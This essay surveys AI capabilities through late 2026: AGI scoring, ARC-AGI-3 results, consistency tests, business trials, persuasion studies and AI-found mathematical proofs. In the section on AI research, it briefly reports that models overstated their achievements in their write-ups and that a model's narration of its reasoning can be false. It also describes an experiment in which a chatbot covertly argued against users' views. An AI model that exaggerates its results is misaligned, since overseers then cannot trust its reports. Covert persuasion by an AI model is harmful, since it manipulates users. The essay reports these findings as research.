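*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. For example, people who can repeat a long string of digits also tend to be good at repeating one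 backwards, so both tasks count as tests of working memory.

Each of the ten abilities contributes 10% of the total, and 100% represents the educated adult. This table gives the share of the available marks that two OpenAI models earned for each ability:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
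| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 40% | 40% |
| Vision | 0% | 40% |
| Hearing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The educated adult gets full marks on every ability, so the human profile on this scale is flat. GPT-5's ability scores differ from their mean by an average of 27 points. The figure for Spiky, an invented system, is 30, so GPT-5's profile is almost as unlike the human one as Spiky's is.

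A plain average may hide how much one severe weakness matters. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that people who are extremely weak in one area usually struggle in general, and combines the ten scores in a way that can take this into account. A standard formula for doing so is

((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p),

where each x is a score and p sets how much the weak scores count. If p is 1, the formula gives the plain average, which is 57% for GPT-5. If p is ½, GPT-5 gets 49%, and as p approaches 0 its total falls to 0%, because it scored nothing for storing memories. The best value of p depends on the job. A translator who forgets every document after finishing it can still translate well, but a manager who forgets every meeting cannot manage.

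*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that although the theory predates the debate about AGI, somebody still had to decide how to adapt the tests to AI, weight them and set the pass mark. Different weights would change the 57% score but not the unevenness across abilities. The scores are also old, as the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026.

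### Comparing models' judgements with people's

Two minds can score equally well on a test and still judge things differently. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 language models on 258 experiments that psychologists had designed to study common sense in people. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as how much blame each person deserves for an accident, or how much the participant would pay somebody to do a chore.

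The main measure is R², the squared correlation between the average human answers and the model's average answers. Suppose people assign three drivers 20, 50 and 80 points of blame out of 100. A model that assigns 40, 70 and 100 gets a perfect score of 1, because its answers follow the same pattern even though each is 20 points higher. Wu and colleagues used another measure, which compares the full spread of answers, to detect such differences.

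| Type of experiment | Best model's R² with people | R² between two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Wu and colleagues found no sign that the models differed from people because they were better than people. In the 11 experiments with published accuracy scores, people averaged 79% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini also agreed with people more in the experiments where it was more accurate relative to them. Faulty data cannot explain much of the mismatch between the models' answers and people's either. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

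Larger models matched people more closely, whereas Studdiford and colleagues had found that size made little difference to how models judge the similarity of objects. Gemini matched people least well on physical reasoning, such as working out how objects in a video will move. Over the same two years, the models' scores on mathematics, science and programming tests rose much faster than their common-sense judgements moved towards people's. The newest model in the study dates from April 2026, so the results don't cover systems released that autumn.

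### How quickly one gap closed

Some of those later systems improved very fast on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, the score for each completed level is

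(moves a typical person needs ÷ moves the AI needs)².

If a person needs 20 moves and the AI needs 40, the AI scores 25%. If the AI needs 200, it scores 1%. A very low score can therefore come from inefficient exploration as well as from failure to finish.

In March, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models that spring. The later scores come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

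| When (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| By early December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By early December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| By early December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two setups differ mainly in memory. The standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes a model writes. The developer's setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses the history when it gets long.

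In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. In the developer's setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning level, including the one with no extra reasoning. Memory problems accounted for much of its apparent difficulty in understanding the games. OpenAI had already found in July that preserving earlier reasoning and compressing the history tripled its scores.

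Zeng and colleagues changed the setup even more by having models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% with no change to its weights. It got a second run at games it had done badly on, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large jump. Low scores in the standard setup were therefore poor evidence that the model couldn't work out unfamiliar rules.

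GPT-6 Astra, run in its developer's setup, used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it learned to win. The human figure is the median for members of the public who finished the level, so a puzzle expert might still use fewer moves than the model. The score also doesn't count thinking time, which helps a player that can think at length before every move.

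GPT-6 Astra's notes were terse but readable. One recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing. An engineer might write the same thing, so unusual skill need not involve strange concepts. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, was impressed that the model built such explicit pictures of the games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he asked how robust the ability was and expected it to work best where answers can be verified.

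### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* tests the opposite end of the range. It contains 136 groups of four closely related questions, on tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. To pass a group, a model had to answer all four questions correctly four times each, and the same five models passed 85.8% of the groups on average.

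Some of that drop follows from simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra has that accuracy but passed 92.4% of the groups, because it kept missing the same few questions and answered the rest reliably. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed on every try, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

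Human testers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the exam's original questions right without calculators or other aids. By the same arithmetic, a person with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. The researchers did not give people the same question repeatedly, and human errors may also cluster, so we can't tell from this exam whether the best models are less consistent than people.

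It does show that people and the models make different mistakes. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the models' weakest skills. In 40% of the cases the models failed, the answer was only off by one or had a single wrong element.

Thinking longer helped Gemini 4 Carbon much less with pictures than with symbols. When the researchers reduced its reasoning from high to low, the share of mathematical and symbolic groups it passed fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while the share of visual groups fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. This suggests that its visual failures came more from how it perceived the pictures than from how long it reasoned about them.

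Even so, the visual weakness is shrinking. GPT-6 Astra passed 73.9% of the visual groups and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90.2%, slightly more than the 88.9% it passed for language and reasoning. Claude Fable rose from 30.5% in version 5.1 to 62.4% in version 5.2. Poor vision may have been only a stage in these systems' development.

Control of a body also lags behind other abilities. Minsky warned that physical skills such as standing up are harder than they feel. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. By contrast, an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, had needed only about half as many moves as a typical person to work out unfamiliar games.

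### Feedback length and its rivals

Later in 2022, Christiano gave an example of how such a profile could arise. He imagined an AI that has learned a great deal about code, servers and users from quick feedback and experiments, but understands the overall business no better than a human does. The example was hypothetical, but he did think that AI would probably have an advantage in short, well-defined decisions.

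Part of the reason is the number of trials needed. If one method succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%, a learner needs roughly 1,600 trials of each to have a good chance of finding out which is better. If a computer can test a piece of code in one second, all 3,200 trials take less than an hour. If each trial means opening a shop and waiting two years, the learner needs 3,200 shops, and by the time the results arrive, the lessons may no longer apply because of changes such as a new bypass around the town.

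This account fits the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3, whose games have fixed rules and clear endings. Wu and colleagues consider it a plausible explanation for why models improved faster at mathematics than at matching human common sense. Pachocki reported that OpenAI's methods favour skills that are easy to measure.

Tests with real businesses support the same conclusion. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an AI agent had 24 hours to expand a small phone app. Its engineering impressed the researchers, but it spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers, gained five users and earned nothing. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports a larger trial in which three leading models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing.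 According to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, one business that printed funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

These trials are weak evidence about planning, because many good businesses lose money in their first three days and nobody gave human founders the same money and time for comparison. For a comparison closer to ordinary employment, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the group's standard for its own employees.

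Memory explains some of the failures at least as well as feedback does. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm whose AI manager set up the electricity and obtained a permit for outdoor tables. The AI also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, bought tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and sometimes failed to order bread in time. A member of the experiment's team suggested that the system lost track of earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text it could process at once. A manager with good judgement but no record of past orders might make the same mistakes.

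The feedback account explains mug counting less well. A program could check a count immediately, at least for pictures it had drawn itself, yet models have been much worse at counting mugs than at algebra. Weak perception explains this more directly, and missing data may be one of its causes, because people rarely mention in captions which mugs are steaming. People also rarely write down how they keep their balance, which could help explain the humanoid's failures.

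Perception may matter even in the games, where a person sees shapes on the screen but an AI may receive 4,096 numbers and have to work out which belong to the same object. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that success on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception, not planning. But the large gains from better memory show that perception cannot be the only obstacle.

Some of the pattern may also come from what researchers can measure. Nobody can show that a model has become better at ten-year planning without waiting ten years, so progress in skills whose results take years to appear is easy to miss. The psychology experiments partly avoid this problem because they can detect changes in judgements that have no correct answer. But they measure how closely a model's judgements resemble people's, and a model could become better at judging blame without its judgements becoming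 more like those of most people.

The time it takes to get feedback therefore explains part of the unevenness, especially the gap between writing code and running a business. Poor memory and weak perception explain other parts, and developers have quickly reduced both weaknesses.

### Persuasion compared with research

Christiano expected AI to become superhuman at research before persuasion if developers aimed for that. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came five months later, and proving theorems is only one part of research. Going by these dates, AI beat experts at persuasion at least as early as it became superhuman at research.

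That counts only mildly against Christiano's guess, because he held part of it "very weakly" and the date of a study depends on when somebody decided to run it. How long feedback takes would have suggested a different order, since the result of asking for a donation is known by the end of the conversation, while a biology experiment can take months. Training models on which answers people prefer may also give them practice in producing text that people like.

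Slower persuasion seems to work less well. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

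The chatbot's skill in open argument did not carry over to slow, hidden influence. People may pay less attention to remarks made in passing, so the difference may not be due to the AI. Outperforming a canvasser is far short of the almost unlimited persuasive power that Christiano took Yudkowsky to expect.

### What tests designed for people miss

Tests made for people can't measure ability beyond the human range. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on the 2025 scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, and a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same marks. The score for each ARC-AGI-3 game is also capped at 100%, however few moves a model needs. A model's strengths can therefore become far less humanlike while its measured profile hardly changes, or even looks more human as its weak scores catch up.

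Such tests also miss failures that no human candidate would have. Intelligence tests were developed from differences between people, and nearly every adult can see which of two cups is in front, so there is little reason to test adults on it. People who write exams on brain scans similarly assume that candidates look at the scans, but Claude 3.5 got the same score on one such exam after the researchers removed the scans.

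In people, one ability is often a good guide to another. An employer hiring a mathematician can almost always assume that she can count mugs. With an AI system, the employer would have to test both abilities, and test them again with each new version.

Tests designed to catch AI out can make it look less capable than it is. Humanity's First Exam kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so its error rates exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general. Similarly, a vision test made up only of pictures that people had misjudged would be a collection of optical illusions, and would make human eyesight seem much worse than it is. In a fairer comparison, researchers would choose the questions before anyone knew who found them hard, and put each one to people and models the same number of times.

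## Is AI science recognisable as science?

Tests designed for people only measure abilities within the human range, so studying a system beyond that range means looking at its discoveries. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had made many, mostly in mathematics. These are relevant to Christiano's suggestion that AI systems might build most of their scientific knowledge through explicit reasoning that people would recognise as science, even if their minds were quite different from ours.

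On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that if the proofs held up, his field had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. He added that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it.

Mathematics is a good field for examining whether AI science is recognisable as science, because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. Readers don't have to trust anyone's account of an experiment, and they can see whether the argument extends methods they know or depends on ideas they don't recognise.

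### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a panel of switches can be set to satisfy every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. One rule might require that switch 1 is up, switch 4 is down, or switch 9 is up. Many practical problems, from chip design to scheduling, can take this form.

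With n switches there are 2ⁿ possible settings, which is 1,024 for 10 switches and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the best method known in August 2026 avoided trying them all and took about 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 switches that is about 400 billion steps instead of about 10³⁰, but each extra switch still adds about 31% to the number of steps.

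Since 1.307 is 2 to the power 0.386, that running time is also 2^(0.386n). In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, which is that for some fixed number c above zero, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If ETH is true, researchers might still reduce 0.386 to 0.2 or 0.01, but they could never reduce it below c.

Other researchers then used ETH to argue that many more problems are hard. One is finding the largest group of people in a town who all know one another. If ETH is true, the time this takes also grows exponentially with the number of people.

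On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted ETH. Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the new algorithm takes at most

2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √log n)

steps, where C is a constant. The number multiplying n in the exponent now shrinks as n grows. With logarithms to base 2, and C set to 1 for simplicity:

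| Number of switches, n | log n | log log n ÷ √log n |
|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) | 16 | 1.00 |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 256 | 0.50 |
| 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 4,096 | 0.19 |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 65,536 | 0.06 |

The last column eventually falls below any c that anyone might propose, so ETH is false.

The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with this running time tries every setting unless there are at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The gain was knowledge about 3-SAT, so it matters a good deal whether people can understand the proof.

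### How a model found the algorithm, and what people did with it

Anthropic published its own refutation within hours. According to its paper, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, after writing 14 million tokens, roughly a hundred novels' worth of text. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The references in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) date OpenAI's preprint to 17 October, so the two companies' models reached the result at almost the same time.

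*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) describes the algorithm's central idea, which is to build up a large network in levels. Each level squares the number of nodes and multiplies the exponent, measured per bit carried on a connection, by a constant factor below 1. If that factor is 1/√2, four levels take a network from 2 nodes to 2¹⁶ and cut the exponent to a quarter. A quarter is 1/√16, and 16 is the base-2 logarithm of 2¹⁶, which would account for the √log n in the formula.

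Computer scientists have long used repeated savings of this kind. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 tables of numbers with seven multiplications instead of eight. He applied the method repeatedly within larger tables, and it saved more multiplications the larger the tables were.

Anthropic's paper also has 92 references, including three on the octonions, an eight-dimensional relative of ordinary numbers. The references connect the proof to existing mathematics, but some may have been added during the rewriting, so the list doesn't reliably show how the model found the algorithm.

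Xu (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report for *China Science Daily*, says that OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the work of understanding and checking its proof. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who invented the hypothesis. Impagliazzo called what OpenAI first sent them completely unreadable, and the team produced a clearer version before the release. They still planned to write a proof that people could read in full. A label on the website where Anthropic published its paper gives the extent of human understanding as "some parts".

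By 28 October, two other people, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had each posted a proof that gave up some of the speed for simplicity, and Fortnow recommended that readers start with O'Donnell's. A month after the announcement, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they described as elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reproduces their statement that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore approaches.

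Theorists also started repairing the results that had depended on ETH. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) turned to a weaker hypothesis from 1990. They proved that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithm doesn't contradict this, because √log n grows more slowly than any power of n. They also showed that the usual way of deriving hardness results still works from the weaker hypothesis.

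Impagliazzo could not read the first version, yet within days other theorists were restating and shortening the argument. That would be very surprising if the argument depended on concepts people can't form. It fits much better with a badly written proof made of learnable ideas. This evidence doesn't cover the model's search, because the 18-page proof explains why the algorithm works but not how Claude found it.

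### Known methods and new ideas

Henry Yuen had a similar first impression of a proof in his own area. He studies games in which two players cannot communicate but share entangled quantum particles. In 2016 he proved that if a referee plays n copies of a game with them at once, their chance of winning every copy falls at least as fast as an inverse power of n. He left open whether it falls exponentially. For 100 copies, a chance that shrinks like 1/n is 1%, while one that shrinks like 0.9ⁿ is about 0.003%.

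An OpenAI model proved the exponential version in August 2026. Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his paper left off and uses further techniques to get past the limits of his strategy. A human colleague might have done the same. However, Yuen had not yet digested the proof, so he may find something stranger in it later.

Some people discount proofs like this because they rely on known mathematics. Bill Gasarch, who shares the blog with Fortnow, once made that point about an AI result. He took it back in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (2026) because he suspects that 99% of theorems use known mathematics. Building on known methods therefore makes AI proofs resemble human ones. It would count against AI only if people regularly invented new methods and AI never did.

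Fortnow thinks there may be such a difference. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (4 November 2026), he wrote that he still believed P versus NP, the most famous open question in his field, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. But he had given up predicting what AI would prove next. In 2022 he dreamed of an AI that could fill in the details of his proofs, and he had not imagined that within five years one would be finding the proofs itself.

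Less than three weeks after that post, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's 1979 algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in its top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows and columns, both combine about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody had found one for the permanent. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, so no comparable shortcut exists.

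Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that many experts had seen the November result as a necessary step towards resolving P versus NP, and quotes Fortnow calling it, for now, the year's most important result in computational complexity. The August results had included a more modest step in the same direction, a proof that formulas for the permanent must have a size of at least about n⁴/log n (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Human researchers advance on hard problems in roughly the same way, taking smaller steps first, although the November proof may have taken a different route. Fortnow's praise concerns the theorem's importance and gives little idea of how unusual the argument is.

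People have had more trouble understanding OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Ten thousand AI agents worked for 88 hours and found a case in which a fluid obeying the equations would accelerate to infinite speed. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Futurism*). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper was "not written for humans" but could help the field after some serious rewriting.

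Mathematicians also accused OpenAI of taking their work, and the company denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The accusation gives some reason to doubt that the proof is alien, since people do not usually recognise their own work in something utterly foreign.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

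Many of these proofs are written in Lean. Users write definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small program checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules.

A successful check establishes that the statement follows from the definitions, but somebody still has to make sure the definitions mean what people think they mean. Suppose a user wants to prove that every prime number above 2 is odd, but mistakenly defines a prime as a number with no divisors at all. There are no such numbers, so the statement is true only because it applies to nothing, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

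Szeider therefore read the statement that OpenAI had verified and found that it does refute ETH. The verified running time is slightly worse than the one in OpenAI's paper, so the Lean check covers the refutation but not the paper's exact running time. People can check a statement this way even when the proof is gigantic, because the statement may be only a few lines long.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November, can be stated briefly, but its proof is 17 million lines long. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37. However, players could see what that move achieved by watching the rest of the game, while mathematicians have no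 similarly short sequence of steps to follow.

A person can check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours in 1985 on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he started presenting it to his adviser, Michael Sipser, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, but Fortnow had none. He really understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

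The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argues that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can be fully certain it is correct. The point about understanding is fair, but human proofs don't meet the demand for full certainty either. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding several celebrated human proofs and trusted their authors and other readers, who are more likely to miss a gap than several independent checking programs are.

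De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would go further and reserve the word "proof" for something people can share and gain insight from. By that definition, the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved. But many published theorems assume the hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them. A certificate of truth supports prediction and action without explaining why the result is true, so it provides part of what "understanding" has meant so far in the debate about AI.

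Explanations may come later than proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to get less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs, until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Proofs by humans have often needed this digesting too. Fortnow gave up on the first proof of the PCP theorem, a landmark result on checking proofs by reading only small parts of them. Irit Dinur later found a much better proof.

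### Research without a proof checker

In response to the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky predicted that its methods would generalise to anything with a definite test, including improving AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Two earlier studies of AI research had less favourable results.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent one that humans had invented and the models had not seen. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. These newer models already knew of the human method, so we can learn little from their results about whether they could have invented it.

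The models also overstated their achievements in their write-ups. A reader can recognise such a paper as science and still be misled by it, and no tool checks for exaggeration the way Lean checks proofs.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis et al. gave AI agents two research questions whose answers had not been published, so the models could not have read them. The agents did all the engineering, and the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Their knowledge of the subject made them well placed to judge, though they may also have preferred their own approach.

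The samples don't quite support the conclusion that AI can do mathematics but not empirical science. OpenAI's model failed on more than 90% of the mathematical problems it received, but the public saw the successes. Epoch AI and Kirgis et al. published the failures. A system that succeeded 10% of the time would have a 73% chance (0.9³) of failing at all three of their tasks.

The tasks were not equally hard, however. No human who tried the mathematical problems had solved them, while people had already found the training method that Epoch AI used for comparison. The models also differed, since the companies used internal systems for much of the mathematics. Still, the two studies show that the agents could carry out the most visible parts of research, such as writing code and running experiments, without reaching a result that experts would accept.

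### Readable output and the thinking behind it

Reviewers reject papers they can't follow, so an AI system with thoroughly alien concepts would have to put its results into human terms to get them accepted. A readable paper is therefore weak evidence about the thinking that produced it.

A model's own account of its thinking doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI published "a model's narration of its thinking process" with each of its August proofs. These narrations might be accurate, or they might be false, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added numbers by carrying the 1.

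The best reply is that Lean has weakened the filter, because people can now accept a proof without being able to read it. The companies released several proofs that experts could barely read. If people later manage to simplify one, that is evidence that it rests on familiar ideas. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people can simplify 60% of important proofs within a month if the proofs rest on familiar ideas, and 10% if they rest on alien ones. A success such as the 18-page refutation of ETH would then multiply the odds in favour of familiar ideas by six. Where people accept only readable papers, a paper's readability doesn't change the odds, because every accepted paper is readable whichever kind of ideas it started from.

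If nobody could understand a proof after a month of trying, that would lower the odds, multiplying them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. By early December, mathematicians had had the Riemann proof for only two weeks. They also probably start with the proofs that look manageable, so the rest may be harder to understand than the first successes suggest.

Christiano's argument can hold even if an AI's thinking is alien, because it requires only that people can examine the AI's arguments. The refutation of ETH meets that standard, but the Riemann proof meets it only in part, since people can check it but can't yet learn from it. Predictions without arguments, like those of the hurricane network, don't meet it at all.

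Even where people can understand a result, they may not have time to. OpenAI solved 372 problems in October and released the solutions in one night. If three experts needed a month to understand each solution, the work would take 93 person-years. AI can also help people understand the results. Fortnow found that Claude wrote up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model did, and he suggests asking an AI for help when a step is hard to follow. Mathematicians who do this will increasingly rely on one AI system to explain what another has discovered.

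## Weaker but faster: what speed, low cost and numbers achieve

OpenAI's 372 solutions came out in one night, faster than anyone could read them. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano expected AI's speed and low cost to matter most at first, and to transform the world well before AI needed superhuman understanding of much of it.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people do things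 that no other animal can.

The alien picture concerns the quality of an AI's understanding, while the weaker-but-faster picture relies on speed and numbers. Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A copy that understands less than a person can't meet that definition, however fast it runs. It could still be part of a collective superintelligence, whose members may be weak.

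Speed and numbers help in different ways. In the guide's example, a person who runs at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately finish only slightly sooner than one. Human groups can make up for this with varied knowledge, which copies of one system lack. But Bostrom points out that a "copy clan" with a common goal would avoid much of the friction of getting people to work together.

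Bostrom also thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two. The most important effect of a fast, shallow system might therefore be to help develop a deep one, so AI research is an important place to look for its effects.

### Speed, price and copies

An adult reads about 240 words a minute and types perhaps 40. A model writing 100 tokens a second, or about 4,500 words a minute, would produce over two million words in an eight-hour day. A person would need almost four working weeks to read them.

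Developers can also run many copies at once. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours in total. A mathematician who works 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that many hours, though an agent may achieve far more or far less in an hour than she does.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, Christiano imagined a world of 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of human ability. He estimated that the cost of having an AI system do a given task halves in about a year. At that rate, one that costs $1,000 today would cost about $31 in five years.

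Total spending on AI can rise even as the price per task falls, because customers can give AI more to do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The $856 is still less than a tenth of what a software developer in the United States typically earns in a month. But the developers' output rose to only about 1.7 times its earlier level, so the company was spending more than ten times as much on the tool for each piece of work.

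### Trying again

Suppose an expert reliably does a task for $1,000. An AI system charges $20 per attempt, a fiftieth as much, and succeeds 20% of the time. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is 0.2. After ten attempts, which cost $200, the chance is 89%.

The system could also succeed 20% of the time on average because it can do some tasks and not others. It might have a 40% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest, or an 80% chance on a quarter and no chance on the rest. More attempts then help much less:

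| Attempts | Cost | All tasks equally hard | Half the tasks impossible for it | Three-quarters impossible for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | $100 | 67% | 46% | 25% |
| 10 | $200 | 89% | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | $1,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% | 25% |

Some failures of real systems repeat in this way, as they did on the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI agents still failed in roughly one of three attempts. If those failures were independent and easy to spot, three attempts would leave only about one task in 27 undone, and unreliability would hardly be a problem.

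Somebody also has to check the attempts. If each attempt costs a and each check costs c, the average cost of a success is

(a + c) ÷ p.

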